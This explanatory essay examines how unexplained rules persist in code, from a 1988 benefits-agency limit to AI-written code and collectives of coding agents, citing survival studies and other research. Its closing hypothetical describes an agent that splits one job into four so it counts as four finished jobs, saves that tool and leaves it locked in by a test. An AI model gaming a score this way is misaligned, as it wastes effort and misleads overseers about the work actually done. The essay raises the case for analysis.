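To explain his claim that some systems have no authors, Weizenbaum recalled that his father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written". Weizenbaum could at least read what was written, imagine the person who wrote it, work out that person's values and then disagree. He thought nobody could do this with the military's huge decision systems, because people had stopped being responsible for the machine's output and there was no longer anyone to argue with.

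Somebody wrote the 26-day limit, but we can't recover that person's values, because they may have chosen 26 out of suspicion of claimants or just to fit a delivery van's timetable. The delay is closer to what Weizenbaum described. One person wrote a test for missing tapes, another merged two departments, and a third set up a review unit for the claims that kept arriving. Each decision was reasonable, but together they produced a long wait that none of the three had designed.

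When Weizenbaum says that responsibility has evaporated, he probably means that nobody accepts it any more, and he thinks that people should. Later in the same essay he insists that computer scientists are responsible for their actions and the consequences, even when distant, anonymous forces seem to make the decisions. He also calls it "thoroughly immoral" to reason that if one person refuses to build a system, somebody else will.

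### Goals and means in code

The 26-day rule looks more like a means than a goal, because it keeps sending certain claims to certain people whether or not this achieves anything. A goal influences many choices, and whoever pursues it will change methods when the old ones stop working. Code can contain something much closer to a goal than this rule is.

Suppose the agency can't review every claim in the queue, so a program sorts them each morning by a score:

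score = weekly benefit in dollars + w × days waited

The weight w determines how much a day of waiting counts. With three claims in the queue, it changes who goes first:

| Claim | Weekly benefit | Days waited | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400 | 2 | 400 | 420 |
| B | $250 | 30 | 250 | 550 |
| C | $300 | 10 | 300 | 400 |

If w is 0, claim B comes last, and nobody will ever review it if enough larger claims arrive every day. If w is 10, claim B comes first. The 26-day limit sorts claims into two groups, but w affects the order of every claim, even for combinations that its author never imagined. If an agency forgot why someone had set w to 0, it would no longer know the reason for many of its decisions.

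The score still doesn't aim at any result. Now suppose the program adjusts the gap limit itself, once a month, to keep overpayments near 10%:

```
IF OVERPAID-PCT > 10
    SUBTRACT 1 FROM GAP-LIMIT
ELSE
    ADD 1 TO GAP-LIMIT
END-IF
```

After three months with overpayments at 12%, the program has lowered the gap limit from 26 days to 23, so someone with a 25-day gap now has to wait. Nobody chose 23, and the limit is now only a means of reaching the 10% goal. If the staff put the limit back to 26, the program will change it again the next month. Anyone who wants to change the program's behaviour permanently has to find and change the 10% target.

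A stopping condition can have a similar effect because it determines when a task counts as finished. Knight Capital's old trading function kept sending orders because it no longer had a working stopping condition. If the agency's reviewers can go home after a hundred claims, they will work differently than if they have to stay until nobody has waited longer than three weeks.

Even a target in code may not be one of the organization's own goals. The agency presumably wants to pay the right people the right amounts, and 10% is only a rough measure of that. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *The purpose of a system is what it rewards*, includes a useful test. An organization can't reasonably claim a higher goal as the system's purpose if it rewards progress on a measure but does nothing to reward the goal itself or to catch people who improve the measure without serving the goal. The monthly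 adjustment fails this test because it doesn't account for how long honest claimants wait. The agency would have a better claim to be pursuing what its officials say they want if it added a limit on waiting times.

### Code that nobody can change

In all these examples, someone at the agency could edit the program, but some smart contracts cannot be edited by anyone. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep in agreement. It can hold money and pay it out automatically when someone meets its conditions. Its makers can keep the power to replace it. If they give up that power or never build it in, the program runs unchanged for as long as the network does, unless the people who run the network agree to override it.

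Such a rule is durable without being very opaque. The code may be public, and its authors may be alive and willing to explain every line. But their failure to correct the program no longer shows that they approve of what it does. For example, a charity's smart contract might pay a grant to every school on a fixed list, and one of the schools might turn out to be a fraud. The payments will continue even if the charity wants to stop them.

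Bant treats what a system's designers leave out as part of its design, so on her approach the charity's decision to launch the contract without any means of stopping it would be the best evidence of what it intended. The charity chose to make its promise unbreakable, perhaps so that donors would trust it. It is fair to hold the charity responsible for risking a payment it couldn't stop, even though it doesn't intend to pay the fraudulent school. The agency's staff, by contrast, could delete the 26-day rule at any time, so each year they leave it in place gives a little more evidence of what they intend.

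### Who answers for the delay

These accounts lead to different conclusions about the claimant who waited five weeks:

| Account | Who is responsible for her wait |
|---|---|
| French | The agency, if the limit came through its decision procedures; otherwise perhaps whoever accepted the program |
| Bant | The agency, unless it can prove a mistake and show that it tried to correct it |
| List and Pettit | The agency, if it was able to judge the rule and change it |
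| Millikan and Dennett | Nobody, on the strength of the rule's function alone |
| Weizenbaum | Nobody accepts responsibility, though the people who build and rely on such systems should |

List and Pettit hold that a group is fit to be responsible for a choice only if it can understand and judge the options and controls what it does. The agency has control, but it might argue in its defence that it can't judge a rule whose reason is no longer known. This defence is weak, because the agency helped cause its own ignorance. It could have kept a record in 1988, asked the programmer before she left, or run a trial since.

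Bant's approach matters most in practice when everyone denies knowing. Her main example is Robodebt, which estimated people's fortnightly income by averaging their annual income and then demanded repayment of supposed debts. The judge in the class action thought that proving ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable was very different from proving they actually knew the scheme was unlawful. Bant argues that the government as an institution did know the scheme would produce false debts. People on benefits often have irregular incomes, so anyone who understood the scheme could see that averages would be wrong for many of them. She presents this as a thought experiment, and the argument works because the flaw was plain from the design, whereas the 26-day limit has no such visible flaw.

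A court can find an intention in the system without protecting the people who run it. The High Court of Australia's *Wills v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission & Ors* (2024) records that, in the college case, the parent company's chief operating officer also appealed, disputing that he was knowingly involved, and that the court dismissed both appeals. But when everyone behind a rule has left, only the institution can still pay compensation and change the code.

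The claimant wants her money and, ideally, a shorter wait next time, and she may not need to prove an intention to get them. If the law sets a deadline for first payments, a court could enforce it without deciding what anyone meant by 26. Intention matters more when a penalty depends on it, or when the public wants to know whether officials were careless or dishonest.

The agency could also give unexplained rules a new author by requiring a named official to adopt or drop each one by a fixed date, after seeing how many claims it affects and how long people wait. If she adopted the 26-day limit, French, Bant, and List and Pettit would all have good grounds to call it the agency's intention from that day. But if she had to get through 500 rules in an afternoon, she would probably sign them all, and the agency would still not have a reason for any of them.

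## Does code written by AI agents lose its reasons and last in the same way?

The programmer who chose 26 days in 1988 probably knew why at the time. Suppose the invented agency now asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and changes code over many steps with limited supervision, to catch people who accidentally claim twice. The agent adds this line to the new Rust program:

```
let duplicate = days_since_last_claim < 9;
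```

The request didn't mention nine days. A developer sees that the tests pass and accepts the change. The nine-day rule could then last as long as the 26-day limit and be as hard to explain. A lot of code now starts this way. Google reports that AI produces 75% of its new code, and Microsoft reports close to 30% of its codebase (Xia and Miller, 2026, *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*). These self-reported figures don't show what happens to the code afterwards.

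### Survival analysis and the hazard ratio

Developers usually propose a change to a shared project as a pull request, a set of edits that someone can review before merging it into the main version. To measure how long merged code lasts, researchers record when someone first changes or deletes each line. But many lines are still unchanged when the study ends. If a line entered the project in June and was still unchanged in December, it lasted at least six months, but how much longer it will last is unknown. Leaving such lines out would make code seem shorter-lived than it is, because only the lines that had changed would count.

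Survival analysis avoids this problem by counting each line for as long as somebody observed it. Researchers can then compare the hazard rates of two groups, meaning how likely their lines are to change at the same age. Suppose 1,000 human lines and 1,000 agent lines have lasted a month, and developers change 100 of the human lines and 83 of the agent lines over the next few days. The hazard ratio is 83/100, or 0.83. A ratio below 1 means that agent code tends to last longer than human code.

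If the ratio stays the same at every age, and S(t) is the share of human-written lines left at age t, then the share of agent-written lines left is S(t)^0.83. For example, when 60% of the human-written lines are left, about 65% of the agent-written lines are left.

### Agent code in 215 repositories

The company GitClear had reported that, as AI assistants spread, developers were revising or reverting more code within two weeks of writing it. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tested whether code from agents is "disposable" in this sense. They followed 648,959 lines from about 2,800 merged pull requests in 215 open-source repositories, roughly half of them from agents, until the end of 2025. They excluded third-party code and automatically generated files, and compared agent lines only with human lines in the same repository.

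They divided the agents into two groups. A developer starts and reviews the work of GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, while Devin's makers offer it as an autonomous engineer that takes on whole tasks. The hazard ratios depended on the agent and on how the researchers counted:

| What counts equally | All agents | Human-supervised agents | Devin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pull request | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
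| Each line | 0.91 | 0.80 | 1.06 |

Only the first two ratios in the top row are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. By the end of the study, developers had changed 28.0% of the agent lines and 34.5% of the human lines, with each pull request weighted equally.

Whether a study counts lines or pull requests matters because a few pull requests are enormous. Rahman and colleagues give an example with 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody ever touches. The reformatting changes 91% of the lines but affects only 1% of the pull requests. Both figures are correct, but the second better describes a typical contribution.

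The ratio for all agents also fell over time, from 1.01 in the first two weeks, which is practically no difference, to 0.65 after 90 days. Part of this may be due to when the code was merged. Developers had merged the supervised agents' work later in the year than most of the human work, and among pull requests merged after mid-May 2025, even Devin's code lasted longer than human code. When the researchers compared only pull requests from the same repository and month, the supervised agents' ratio rose to 0.96, though few months had enough of both kinds for a precise estimate.

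So agent code didn't prove disposable, but the evidence that it lasts longer is weaker.

### Eighty-eight analyses of the same code

The same researchers then checked how far their answer depended on their methods. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, ran 88 analyses of the code from the first study, each with a different but defensible combination of choices. For instance, they varied whether to follow a line by its position or its content, and whether renaming a variable counts as a change. Half the analyses concerned human-supervised agents and half concerned Devin:

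| Code from | Lasted longer than human code | No clear difference | Changed sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-supervised agents | 24 | 19 | 1 |
| Devin | 1 | 40 | 3 |

For the supervised agents, 42 of the 44 hazard ratios were below 1, so the choice of method affected the size of the difference but rarely its direction. Most of the difference came from Copilot, whose lines were about a third less likely to change than human lines in the same repositories. The results for the other three supervised agents were too uncertain to show a difference.

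Devin's result depended heavily on how the researchers calculated the uncertainty. If one commit (a saved set of changes) reformats 10,000 lines, that is one decision, but a method that treats lines as independent counts it as 10,000 pieces of evidence. When Rahman and colleagues compared code across repositories with that method, they found that people changed Devin's code sooner in 15 of 22 analyses. When they allowed for lines in the same repository changing together, they found this in only three. They got about as many by shuffling the authorship labels, so chance could explain those three.

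But this doesn't show that Devin's code lasts as long as human code. Only 31 repositories contained both kinds, too few to detect a difference unless people changed Devin's code at less than a third of the rate of human code or more than three times that rate. A single pull request also contained 41.7% of Devin's lines, and developers had changed hardly any of them.

### Studies that disagree

Other researchers have reached different conclusions about how long agent code lasts. Popescu and colleagues, whose work Rahman and colleagues review, checked code after three days, one week and three weeks, and found that human contributions survived intact more often than those of any agent they studied. In a similar comparison on Rahman and colleagues' own data, 91.7% of human lines were unchanged after three weeks, compared with 96.1% of Copilot's and 81.8% of Claude Code's. When they compared code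 only within the same repositories, the only clear difference was that Copilot's lasted longer. Some projects rewrite their code more often than others, and in a comparison across projects this can look like a property of the agent.

Xia and Miller followed lines of code in 182 repositories for about a year and found that people changed agent and human code at similar overall rates, but agent code received corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, at a 46% higher rate. The maintenance burden of a project's agent code was also about 6% higher for every additional ten percentage points of its changes that the project merged without review. This is a correlation, and projects that skip reviews may have other bad habits.

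The finding about bug fixes depends on working out why somebody made each change, usually from a short message. Rahman and colleagues describe a commit that restyled 128 lines written by Devin. Their keyword rules counted it as a bug fix because the message began with "fix". When they repeated Xia and Miller's comparison on their own data, agent code needed fewer corrections if keyword rules sorted the messages and more if language models did. Neither result was statistically significant. These results make the 46% less certain, but they don't refute Xia and Miller, whose sorting method agreed much better with a human reader.

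In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people. The agents' files received about half as many changes in the first month, and the gap narrowed from the fourth month. Changes to the agents' files most often added features, while changes to the human files most often fixed bugs, which is roughly the opposite of what Xia and Miller found.

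Researchers agree more on who does the later work. People made 83% of the later commits to agents' files in the study by Sawada and colleagues, and 87.7% of those that changed agent code in the 215 repositories. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the original agent made most follow-up fixes, but they counted only fixes. The human share may be too high, because developers can commit an agent's changes under their own names. When Rahman and colleagues also counted commits that credited an agent as co-author, the human share fell to 83.7%. Even so, a human who didn't choose the nine-day rule will probably have to maintain it.

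### What an unchanged line can mean

All these studies cover about a year at most, whereas the median line of human code in the earlier study of 89 repositories lasted 2.4 years. The hazard ratio moved from 1.01 to 0.65 within a single year, so there's no basis for assuming that it would stay at 0.83 for decades. If it did, the share of lines left after 38 years in the earlier table with a falling risk of change would rise from 6.25% to 10%.

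The pull requests from the 215 repositories also all predate August 2025, and companies have since released much more capable agents. All the repositories are open-source, so the results may not apply to a benefits agency or a bank.

A line may also stay unchanged because it is correct. Sawada and colleagues suggest that developers may instead avoid code they find hard to understand, or that nobody may be using it. Weizenbaum's argument would lead us to expect the avoidance, while the unused code resembles Knight Capital's Power Peg before the day it ran. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to ask developers what they understand and record which code runs.

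The studies also can't test the most important cause of durability in old systems, which is that the people who knew the reasons have left. Most of the developers who accepted this code have had little time to leave. But if they never knew the reasons, the code could be opaque long before any of them leave.

### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

Naur thought a program died when the team that understood it broke up. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, describes how understanding can disappear while the whole team is still there. In a course she taught, student teams built software products. By the eighth week, one team was stuck because simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

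Programmers have long used the term technical debt for shortcuts in code that make later changes more expensive. Storey adds cognitive debt, along with the intent debt mentioned earlier:

| Debt | Where it is | What is missing | The nine-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | In the code | A structure that is easy to change | Six programs each contain their own copy of the number |
| Cognitive | In people | The team's shared understanding | No developer can predict what will happen if 9 becomes 12 |
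| Intent | In documents and other records | Goals, constraints and reasons | Nothing explains why the number is 9 |

Each debt can exist without the others. If the agency had kept the agent's reason in a file that nobody had read, it would have cognitive debt but little intent debt. If a developer remembered the reason but hadn't written it down, the agency would have intent debt but little cognitive debt, at least until that developer resigned. Storey also argues that one debt can lead to another, since newcomers can't understand a system whose purpose nobody recorded, and people who don't understand a system tend to make bad changes to it.

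She thinks AI may reduce technical debt while adding to the other two. Even a programmer who writes messy code has to work out what it should do, and so gains a partial understanding of it. Someone who accepts an agent's code can skip that effort. The nine-day rule could therefore be part of a tidy, well-tested program that nobody at the agency can explain.

Storey supports this framework with examples and other people's research, but doesn't measure the debts. Her student team might also have got stuck without AI, as beginners in a hurry often do. She lists signs researchers could look for, such as changes with unexpected results, newcomers who take a long time to learn the system, and agents that write technically correct code that doesn't serve its purpose.

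Cognitive debt has some experimental support. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled study by Alakmeh and colleagues in which people whom AI had steered through programming tasks could finish them but were significantly worse at explaining what they had done. This finding is about individuals and single tasks, so a team could still manage if somebody else understood the code.

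### What practitioners report

Tavantzis and colleagues collected 76 accounts of this problem, mostly from outside academic journals, including blog posts, company articles and online discussions. They searched Google and sites such as LinkedIn, Medium and Reddit between May and September 2026. They scored each account out of ten for qualities such as the author's expertise and the evidence given, and kept those scoring at least five.

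In these accounts, a gap in understanding can grow unnoticed while the code works and passes its tests, until someone has to change or explain the code. The writers blame the speed at which AI produces code, shallower reviews and pressure to deliver. They report that maintenance and debugging become harder and knowledge gets scattered across the team. Their remedies include keeping each change small enough to review properly, writing down the reasons for a design, and refusing to merge code until somebody can explain it.

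The accounts are good evidence that some programmers recognize the problem, but they can't show how common it is. The researchers searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "lack of understanding", so they were more likely to find people who had noticed a loss than people who hadn't. Many accounts were also responses to an earlier post by Storey, a co-author of the review. The researchers left out responses that merely restated her position, and deliberately didn't report how often each complaint appeared.

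Tavantzis and colleagues and Storey agree that the problem isn't new, because programmers have always copied code from websites and used libraries they didn't fully understand. They argue that AI has changed its scale and speed, which is plausible given how much code companies now say AI writes. But settling the point would require measuring how fast understanding was disappearing before and after developers began using agents, and nobody in the review did that.

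### Instructions in context files

Many projects now give their agents written instructions. A context file is a text file in a code repository that instructs coding agents, often under the name AGENTS.md. The invented agency's might include these lines:

```
Store every date as YYYY-MM-DD.
Run all the tests before proposing a change.
Do not change the 26-day gap limit.
```

*Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) summarizes two meetings of researchers and engineers, each with about 30 to 40 people. Participants stressed the need to manage such files over the long term because they are a source of intent. Some participants from industry also said they were putting more effort into maintaining specifications, prompts and trajectories (step-by-step records of what an agent did) along with the code. These are anecdotes from invited experts, who did not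 report whether the files improved agents' work.

A context file can also make an unexplained rule last longer. The third instruction above protects the 26-day limit without giving a reason. A new programmer might ask who wrote the instruction, but each agent that follows it will leave the limit alone. A much more useful instruction would be "Do not change the 26-day gap limit until the claims office confirms that no other program depends on it," which includes the concern and a way to resolve it.

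Instructions and explanations can go out of date quickly when agents write the code. Storey (2026) gives an example from her own project in *Cognitive Tours*. In one evening of work with AI, she made more than 20 commits, including some that gave each of her student teams a separate site and database. The next day, an AI tool compared the recent changes with her written records and found that this design contradicted a decision still marked as accepted. She writes that a new collaborator would have learned "the opposite of what the code did". The records had gone out of date within a day, even though nobody had left. She recorded the new decision some days later.

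### Records of an agent's reasons

Agents might make it easier to keep reasons, because they already do much of their work in writing. Storey compares tools that keep different parts of this record:

| Tool | What it keeps | When |
|---|---|---|
| Spec Kit, Kiro | Requirements and plans | Before anyone writes the code |
| SpecStory | Conversations between developers and AI | During the work |
| Bram | Proposals, human approvals and work sessions | During and after the work |
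| DeepWiki, Code Wiki | Descriptions of the code, written by AI | After the work |
| Cognitive Tours | Goals, reasons and open questions, written mainly by people | At any stage |

These tools would differ in how much they help someone find out why the agency's duplicate check uses nine days. The requirements would show only that somebody wanted to catch duplicate claims. An AI-written description would probably be that the program flags a second claim within nine days, which is already clear from the code. A saved conversation might contain the agent's explanation, such as "most duplicates arrive within nine days".

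Storey, who built Cognitive Tours, asks people to write the explanations because she thinks the effort helps them understand the system. She warns that AI-written documents can give only the appearance of understanding. Her tool is still a proposal, and she plans to test whether explanations by people work better than those by AI. She accepts that having people write them may be an unnecessary burden.

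Even a complete conversation shows only what the agent wrote, which may not be what led to its choice. The agent may have counted the duplicates in a file of past claims, copied the nine from another program, or picked a plausible number and then written a plausible justification. It could have written the sentence about most duplicates in any of these cases.

A record of the agent's actions is better evidence than its explanation. If the record shows that the agent searched 10,000 old claims and found 96% of the duplicates within nine days, staff can repeat the search to check the result. If it shows no search, they have good reason to doubt the explanation. So an agency that wants to keep the reasons should save the commands and their results as well as the conversation.

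The agency could also give the agent the same task again, which was never possible with the programmer from 1988. Suppose the agent chooses nine days in 19 of 20 runs with the file of past claims, but in 20 runs without the file it chooses 7, 10, 14 and 30 days in no clear pattern. The file then very probably led to the original choice, whatever the agent wrote about it. This test requires the original request, the files as they were that day, and the same model, which its supplier may have withdrawn. Although the test could show where the nine came from, somebody at the agency would still have to decide whether nine days is a sensible limit.

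## Would a collective of AI agents fix its goals in the tools it writes?

A developer accepted the nine-day rule, so at least one person at the agency had a chance to question it. Suppose the agency now has 40 agents that maintain its programs around the clock and write scripts for one another that no developer reads. These agents form an AI collective, a group of agents, often short-lived copies of one model, that work on shared tasks and leave files and tools for one another. When an agent's session ends, its successor knows only what it finds in those files. Any goal that outlasts a session has to come from the model, from people, or from the files.

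Researchers have only recently begun to study such files. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveys 124 papers on libraries of reusable procedures for agents, 103 of them from the first five months of 2026.

### What remains when a session ends

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Loosely-Structured Software*, describe a system of agents as a collection of lasting files, including prompts, plans, code and memories. At each step, the system selects some of this material and puts it in front of the model. They compare the files to a hard drive and the selection to a computer's working memory. The invented agency's files might hold six kinds of material:

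| What remains | Example | How it affects a later agent |
|---|---|---|
| Script or tool | A function that reads dates from old tapes | The agent can call it without reading it |
| Written skill | A page on how to check a claim | The agent reads it and works out what it means |
| Shared memory | A note that the records office closes on Fridays | The agent sees it if a search brings it up |
| Test | A claim with a 27-day gap must go to review | Any change that gives another answer fails |
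| Scoring function | Count the jobs finished each day | It determines which work counts as good |
| Work assignment | A script that gives jobs to agents | It determines which jobs the agent ever sees |

Agents have written libraries for themselves since at least Voyager (2023), an agent that played the video game Minecraft. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, Voyager wrote its skills as code, tried them in the game, and stored the ones that worked. It indexed them by plain-language descriptions so that it could find them later.

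Many tools that agents write don't outlast the task they were written for. Live-SWE-agent builds search and editing tools while it repairs a program, but it reuses them mainly within the same repair, according to the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026). *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026) likewise describes the tools of several such systems as typically "ephemeral". Tools that disappear with the task can't fix a collective's goals, so this can happen only where designers have given the agents a library that carries over to later tasks.

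### One tool from creation to reuse

*Beyond Task Completion* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) logs what happens to tools that agents write. In each session of its benchmark, an agent works through 11 tasks in a fixed order and can add tools to a library as it goes. In one sample record, the agent reached a task that required something the supplied tools couldn't do. It wrote a 47-line function, decode_abr_format, in three model calls, used it immediately and passed the task. Later tasks in the session give the agent chances to reuse such a function, combine it with others, and try it on malformed data.

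The record ends when the tool is created, and the library resets after each session. *TimeSage-EV* (2026) shows how a tool can reach a later agent. Its agents analyse data that arrive period by period and can save a small function with a name, a description and notes. From the next period on, the agent can call the function as a tool. The instructions list the saved functions and tell the agent to use one instead of writing its own version. The agent can look up the full code, but it normally sees only the short description.

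Suppose an agent wrote the agency's date-reading function for a task in which every date fell after 2000, so the function puts 20 in front of each two-digit year. A later agent, which never saw that task, uses the function on a file from 1998 and gets 2098. The function gives no error, and its description, "converts tape dates", doesn't mention the assumption.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy found many tools that failed without warning. They kept 222 tools written by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and tested each on new inputs of the kind it was meant to handle. Of these, 215 ran without crashing but scored zero. Hand-written tools got full marks on the same tests, so the tests could be passed. The checks during the session had covered only the answers to tasks, not the tools themselves.

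Many of the tools were probably bad from the start, since the agents had completed only about a third of the tasks that could be checked. A stronger model might do much better. But the study shows that a tool can enter a library and stay there without working as described.

### Do agents' programs mirror their arrangement?

When several agents write one program, the way they divide the work may also leave traces in it, as Conway's law would suggest. *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) cites the law and reports an experiment on 51 small programming tasks. In each task, two agents that couldn't communicate wrote different parts of one Python class, a unit of code that combines data with functions that use it. One agent was told to store data as lists, and the other as dictionaries, in which a program looks items up by a label. If one agent puts claims in a list and the other tries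 to look them up by claim number, the two parts may fail together even though each is sensible on its own.

Neither agent in the pair saw the code that sets up the shared data. For comparison, a single agent that did see it wrote the whole class. Chacón Sartori then gave the agents less and less detail about what to write. The table shows the average share of tests passed, using Claude Sonnet 4:

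| What the agents received | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full descriptions without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Simplified descriptions that don't name the data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Only the functions' names and inputs | 55.8% | 24.6% |

The pair did about 30 to 35 points worse at every level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results. Part of the gap arose because the pair couldn't see the setup code. In a follow-up where everyone could see it, the gap averaged 15.7 points. The pair still had opposing instructions, however. Chacón Sartori argues that these stand in for the different habits and prompts of real agents, but they make it hard to say how often agents would clash without them.

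A third agent could repair the damage when it received the two halves and the full descriptions. Its merged class passed 88.9% of tests, about the same as a single agent's. With only names and inputs, the merged class passed 52.7%, and a list of the conflicts between the halves didn't help. The agent with full descriptions may have rewritten much of the class, so this result may reflect what one well-informed agent can do alone.

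The experiment uses Conway's law but doesn't test it. Chacón Sartori treats the written description as the agents' communication, but he doesn't vary who can talk to whom, and he measures whether the code works, not how it is divided. The results do support one step in Conway's reasoning, that people who build two connected parts need to agree on a format.

*How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) comes a little closer, because it varies how the agents are arranged, for example by adding a tester or a debugger. The arrangement affected all five measures of code complexity in both models. But each task calls for one short function, which has no separate parts to compare with the agents' roles.

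Researchers could test whether mirroring holds among agents by replacing the invented agency's three teams with three agents, one each for the record loader, the claims programs and the payment run. The Records and Payments agents would be able to exchange messages in half the trials. If mirroring holds, the payment run should look up employment records directly more often in those trials.

### Conventions that no agent remembers choosing

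Agents can also settle on a shared practice that nobody designed. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran a game 432 times with 16 agents, all using Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each round, two connected agents each chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. No letter was better than another. Every agent had three neighbours and could see only its last two, five or ten games.

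The researchers used eight networks. In four of them, which they call decentralized, short paths linked all the agents. The other four, which they call centralized, had tighter local clusters or longer paths between agents:

| Network | Games remembered | Pairs that matched at the end | Rounds until the group settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Decentralized | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
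| Centralized | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Centralized | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

A group counted as settled once the number of letters in use stayed close to its final level. That level could be more than one letter, and the centralized groups kept more letters in use than the decentralized ones. With a long memory they settled quickly, but different clusters tended to settle on different letters. Longer memory left more competing letters in both kinds of network, probably because agents held on to old results that no longer helped.

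The agents with the shortest memory each played about 200 games over the 1,600 rounds, so by the end they had no record of how their letter had become popular. The convention lasted anyway, because they kept meeting others that used it. A collective could therefore keep a practice after losing every record of its origin, even without writing the practice into a tool.

The same 16 agents played throughout, so the study didn't test whether a convention survives when newcomers replace everyone. The agents also had no reason to change letters. Researchers could address both limitations by replacing the agents one at a time and then offering a higher reward for a different letter.

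### Lost reasons and shared blind spots

An embedded rule tends to last if its authors left without explaining it, a machine enforces it, much else depends on it, and testing its removal takes a lot of work. In an AI collective, the authors leave at the end of every session, while those in a government agency may take decades to leave.

In some designs, agents pass on very little of what they knew. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Sander, Pan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that each agent give the next ones only a short summary, without its detailed reasoning, to avoid overloading them. In their own system, the researchers tell each agent to summarize what it did but don't ask it to explain why. An agent that picked a threshold might report the number without the reason. They didn't measure how often this happens, so the loss of reasons is an inference from the design.

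Designers can also preserve the reasons behind decisions. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) describes SkillHone, a system that keeps the history of decisions about a skill, with the evidence behind them, from one session to the next. An agent can write down its reason in seconds when it makes a decision. It is not yet known whether later agents would look for that reason before relying on the rule.

Successors may also fail to question a rule because they are copies of its author. A second copy of the same model might find 26 days natural even if a new programmer at the agency would find it odd. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert provide some indirect evidence that switching to a different model may not bring in a different opinion. When they showed 240 situations from their game to two models from other companies, the models chose the same letter as Gemini 95.4% and 94.2% of the time. But recent games often made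 one letter the obvious choice, so this agreement doesn't show that the models share mistakes.

Copies of one model don't always behave alike. Sander and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same system gave persistently inconsistent results, and pairs in Chacón Sartori's study wrote incompatible code when their instructions differed. Copies may plausibly share blind spots, but these studies don't establish that they do.

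### Code that runs and text that agents read

The agency's COBOL program applied the 26-day rule without anyone reading it. A function written by an agent likewise applies its rule for every agent that calls it, even if none of them read it. A test can protect the rule further. The agents that translated Bun kept correcting the new program until it passed the old tests, so in practice they treated those tests as the specification.

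Written instructions constrain agents less than tools do. Zhang and colleagues point out that agents interpret written skills and often rewrite them, while tools have fixed interfaces. One agent may follow a file as instructions while another analyses it as an object. An agent that reads "send claims with a long gap to review" could decide that a hospital stay explains the gap, as a clerk might have done. Written instructions therefore restore some of the chances to bend or question a rule that are lost when the rule is automated, although an instruction that specifies 26 days leaves little to interpret. Zhang and colleagues argue mainly from design and don't measure how much agents' readings differ.

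### What depends on an agent's tool

There is little evidence that agents build many layers of tools on top of one another. In Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's benchmark, only one task in 11 requires the agent to combine tools, and the library then resets. Li reports that some platforms hold hundreds or thousands of skills, but skills in a large collection need not depend on each other.

There is better evidence that designers want to clear out old tools. In *SELM*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a library manager that records how reliable and useful each skill seems, then keeps or prunes it accordingly. It did better than the alternatives in most settings on four benchmarks. Agents have good reason to prune, because the skills they write can hurt their performance. *SoK* cites SkillsBench, a benchmark in which agents with self-written skills did 1.3 percentage points worse on average than agents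 with no skills. Still, Li notes that people often write a library once and rarely update it.

Pruning needs some measure of usefulness, and that measure may be where a goal is most likely to become fixed. Suppose the agency's library keeps whichever tools help agents finish the most jobs. The tools may be replaced every week, but that count still determines which ones stay. The function that calculates the score would then be the only old code in the library. None of these studies tests this possibility.

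### The price of trying a change

For the invented agency, a trial removal of the 26-day rule cost more than it could save. Agents can try many changes for very little money. The 318 runs in Chacón Sartori's merging experiment cost $3.54, or about a cent each. Those programs were tiny and already had tests, so trials on a benefits system would cost far more, but the price should still fall enough to make cost a weaker reason for old rules to last.

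A change that is easy to make isn't necessarily correct. *Repo2Skill-Evo* examined skills that describe how to use a particular software project. After a new release, parts of a skill may be wrong, but agents can still load it without any warning. For 105 releases from 57 projects, the researchers gave agents the old skills and the official record of changes. Half the releases had made at least 92 lines of the skills out of date.

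They scored six leading models on F1, which combines how many outdated lines an agent changed with how well it left the others alone. Suppose 100 lines are out of date, and an agent changes 80 lines, 60 of which are among those 100. Then

F1 = 2 × 60 / (100 + 80) = 67%.

This agent would have left 40 outdated lines in place and altered 20 that were fine. The six models scored between 29.9% and 69.7%. They often missed some of the files that a release affected, even though they had been told that something had changed. An agent busy with another task would have less reason to look for those files.

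### A 26-minute limit

The two sides of the argument meet in a small example. One of the agency's agents writes a script to assign work. Daytime sessions end after 30 minutes, and an agent needs four minutes to save its files, so the script sends longer jobs to an overnight queue:

```
queue = "overnight" if minutes > 26 else "day"
```

The agent doesn't record the reason. The agency scores its agents by the number of jobs they finish before evening. A later agent notices that its 96-minute job will go to the overnight queue and add nothing to the day's score. It splits the job into four 24-minute parts, each of which needs two more minutes to reread the files. The work now takes 104 minutes but counts as four finished jobs. The agent saves its splitting tool in the library, where the high score keeps it from being pruned. Another agent adds a test that fails if any daytime job exceeds 26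 minutes, and a third writes "split long jobs" in the shared instructions.

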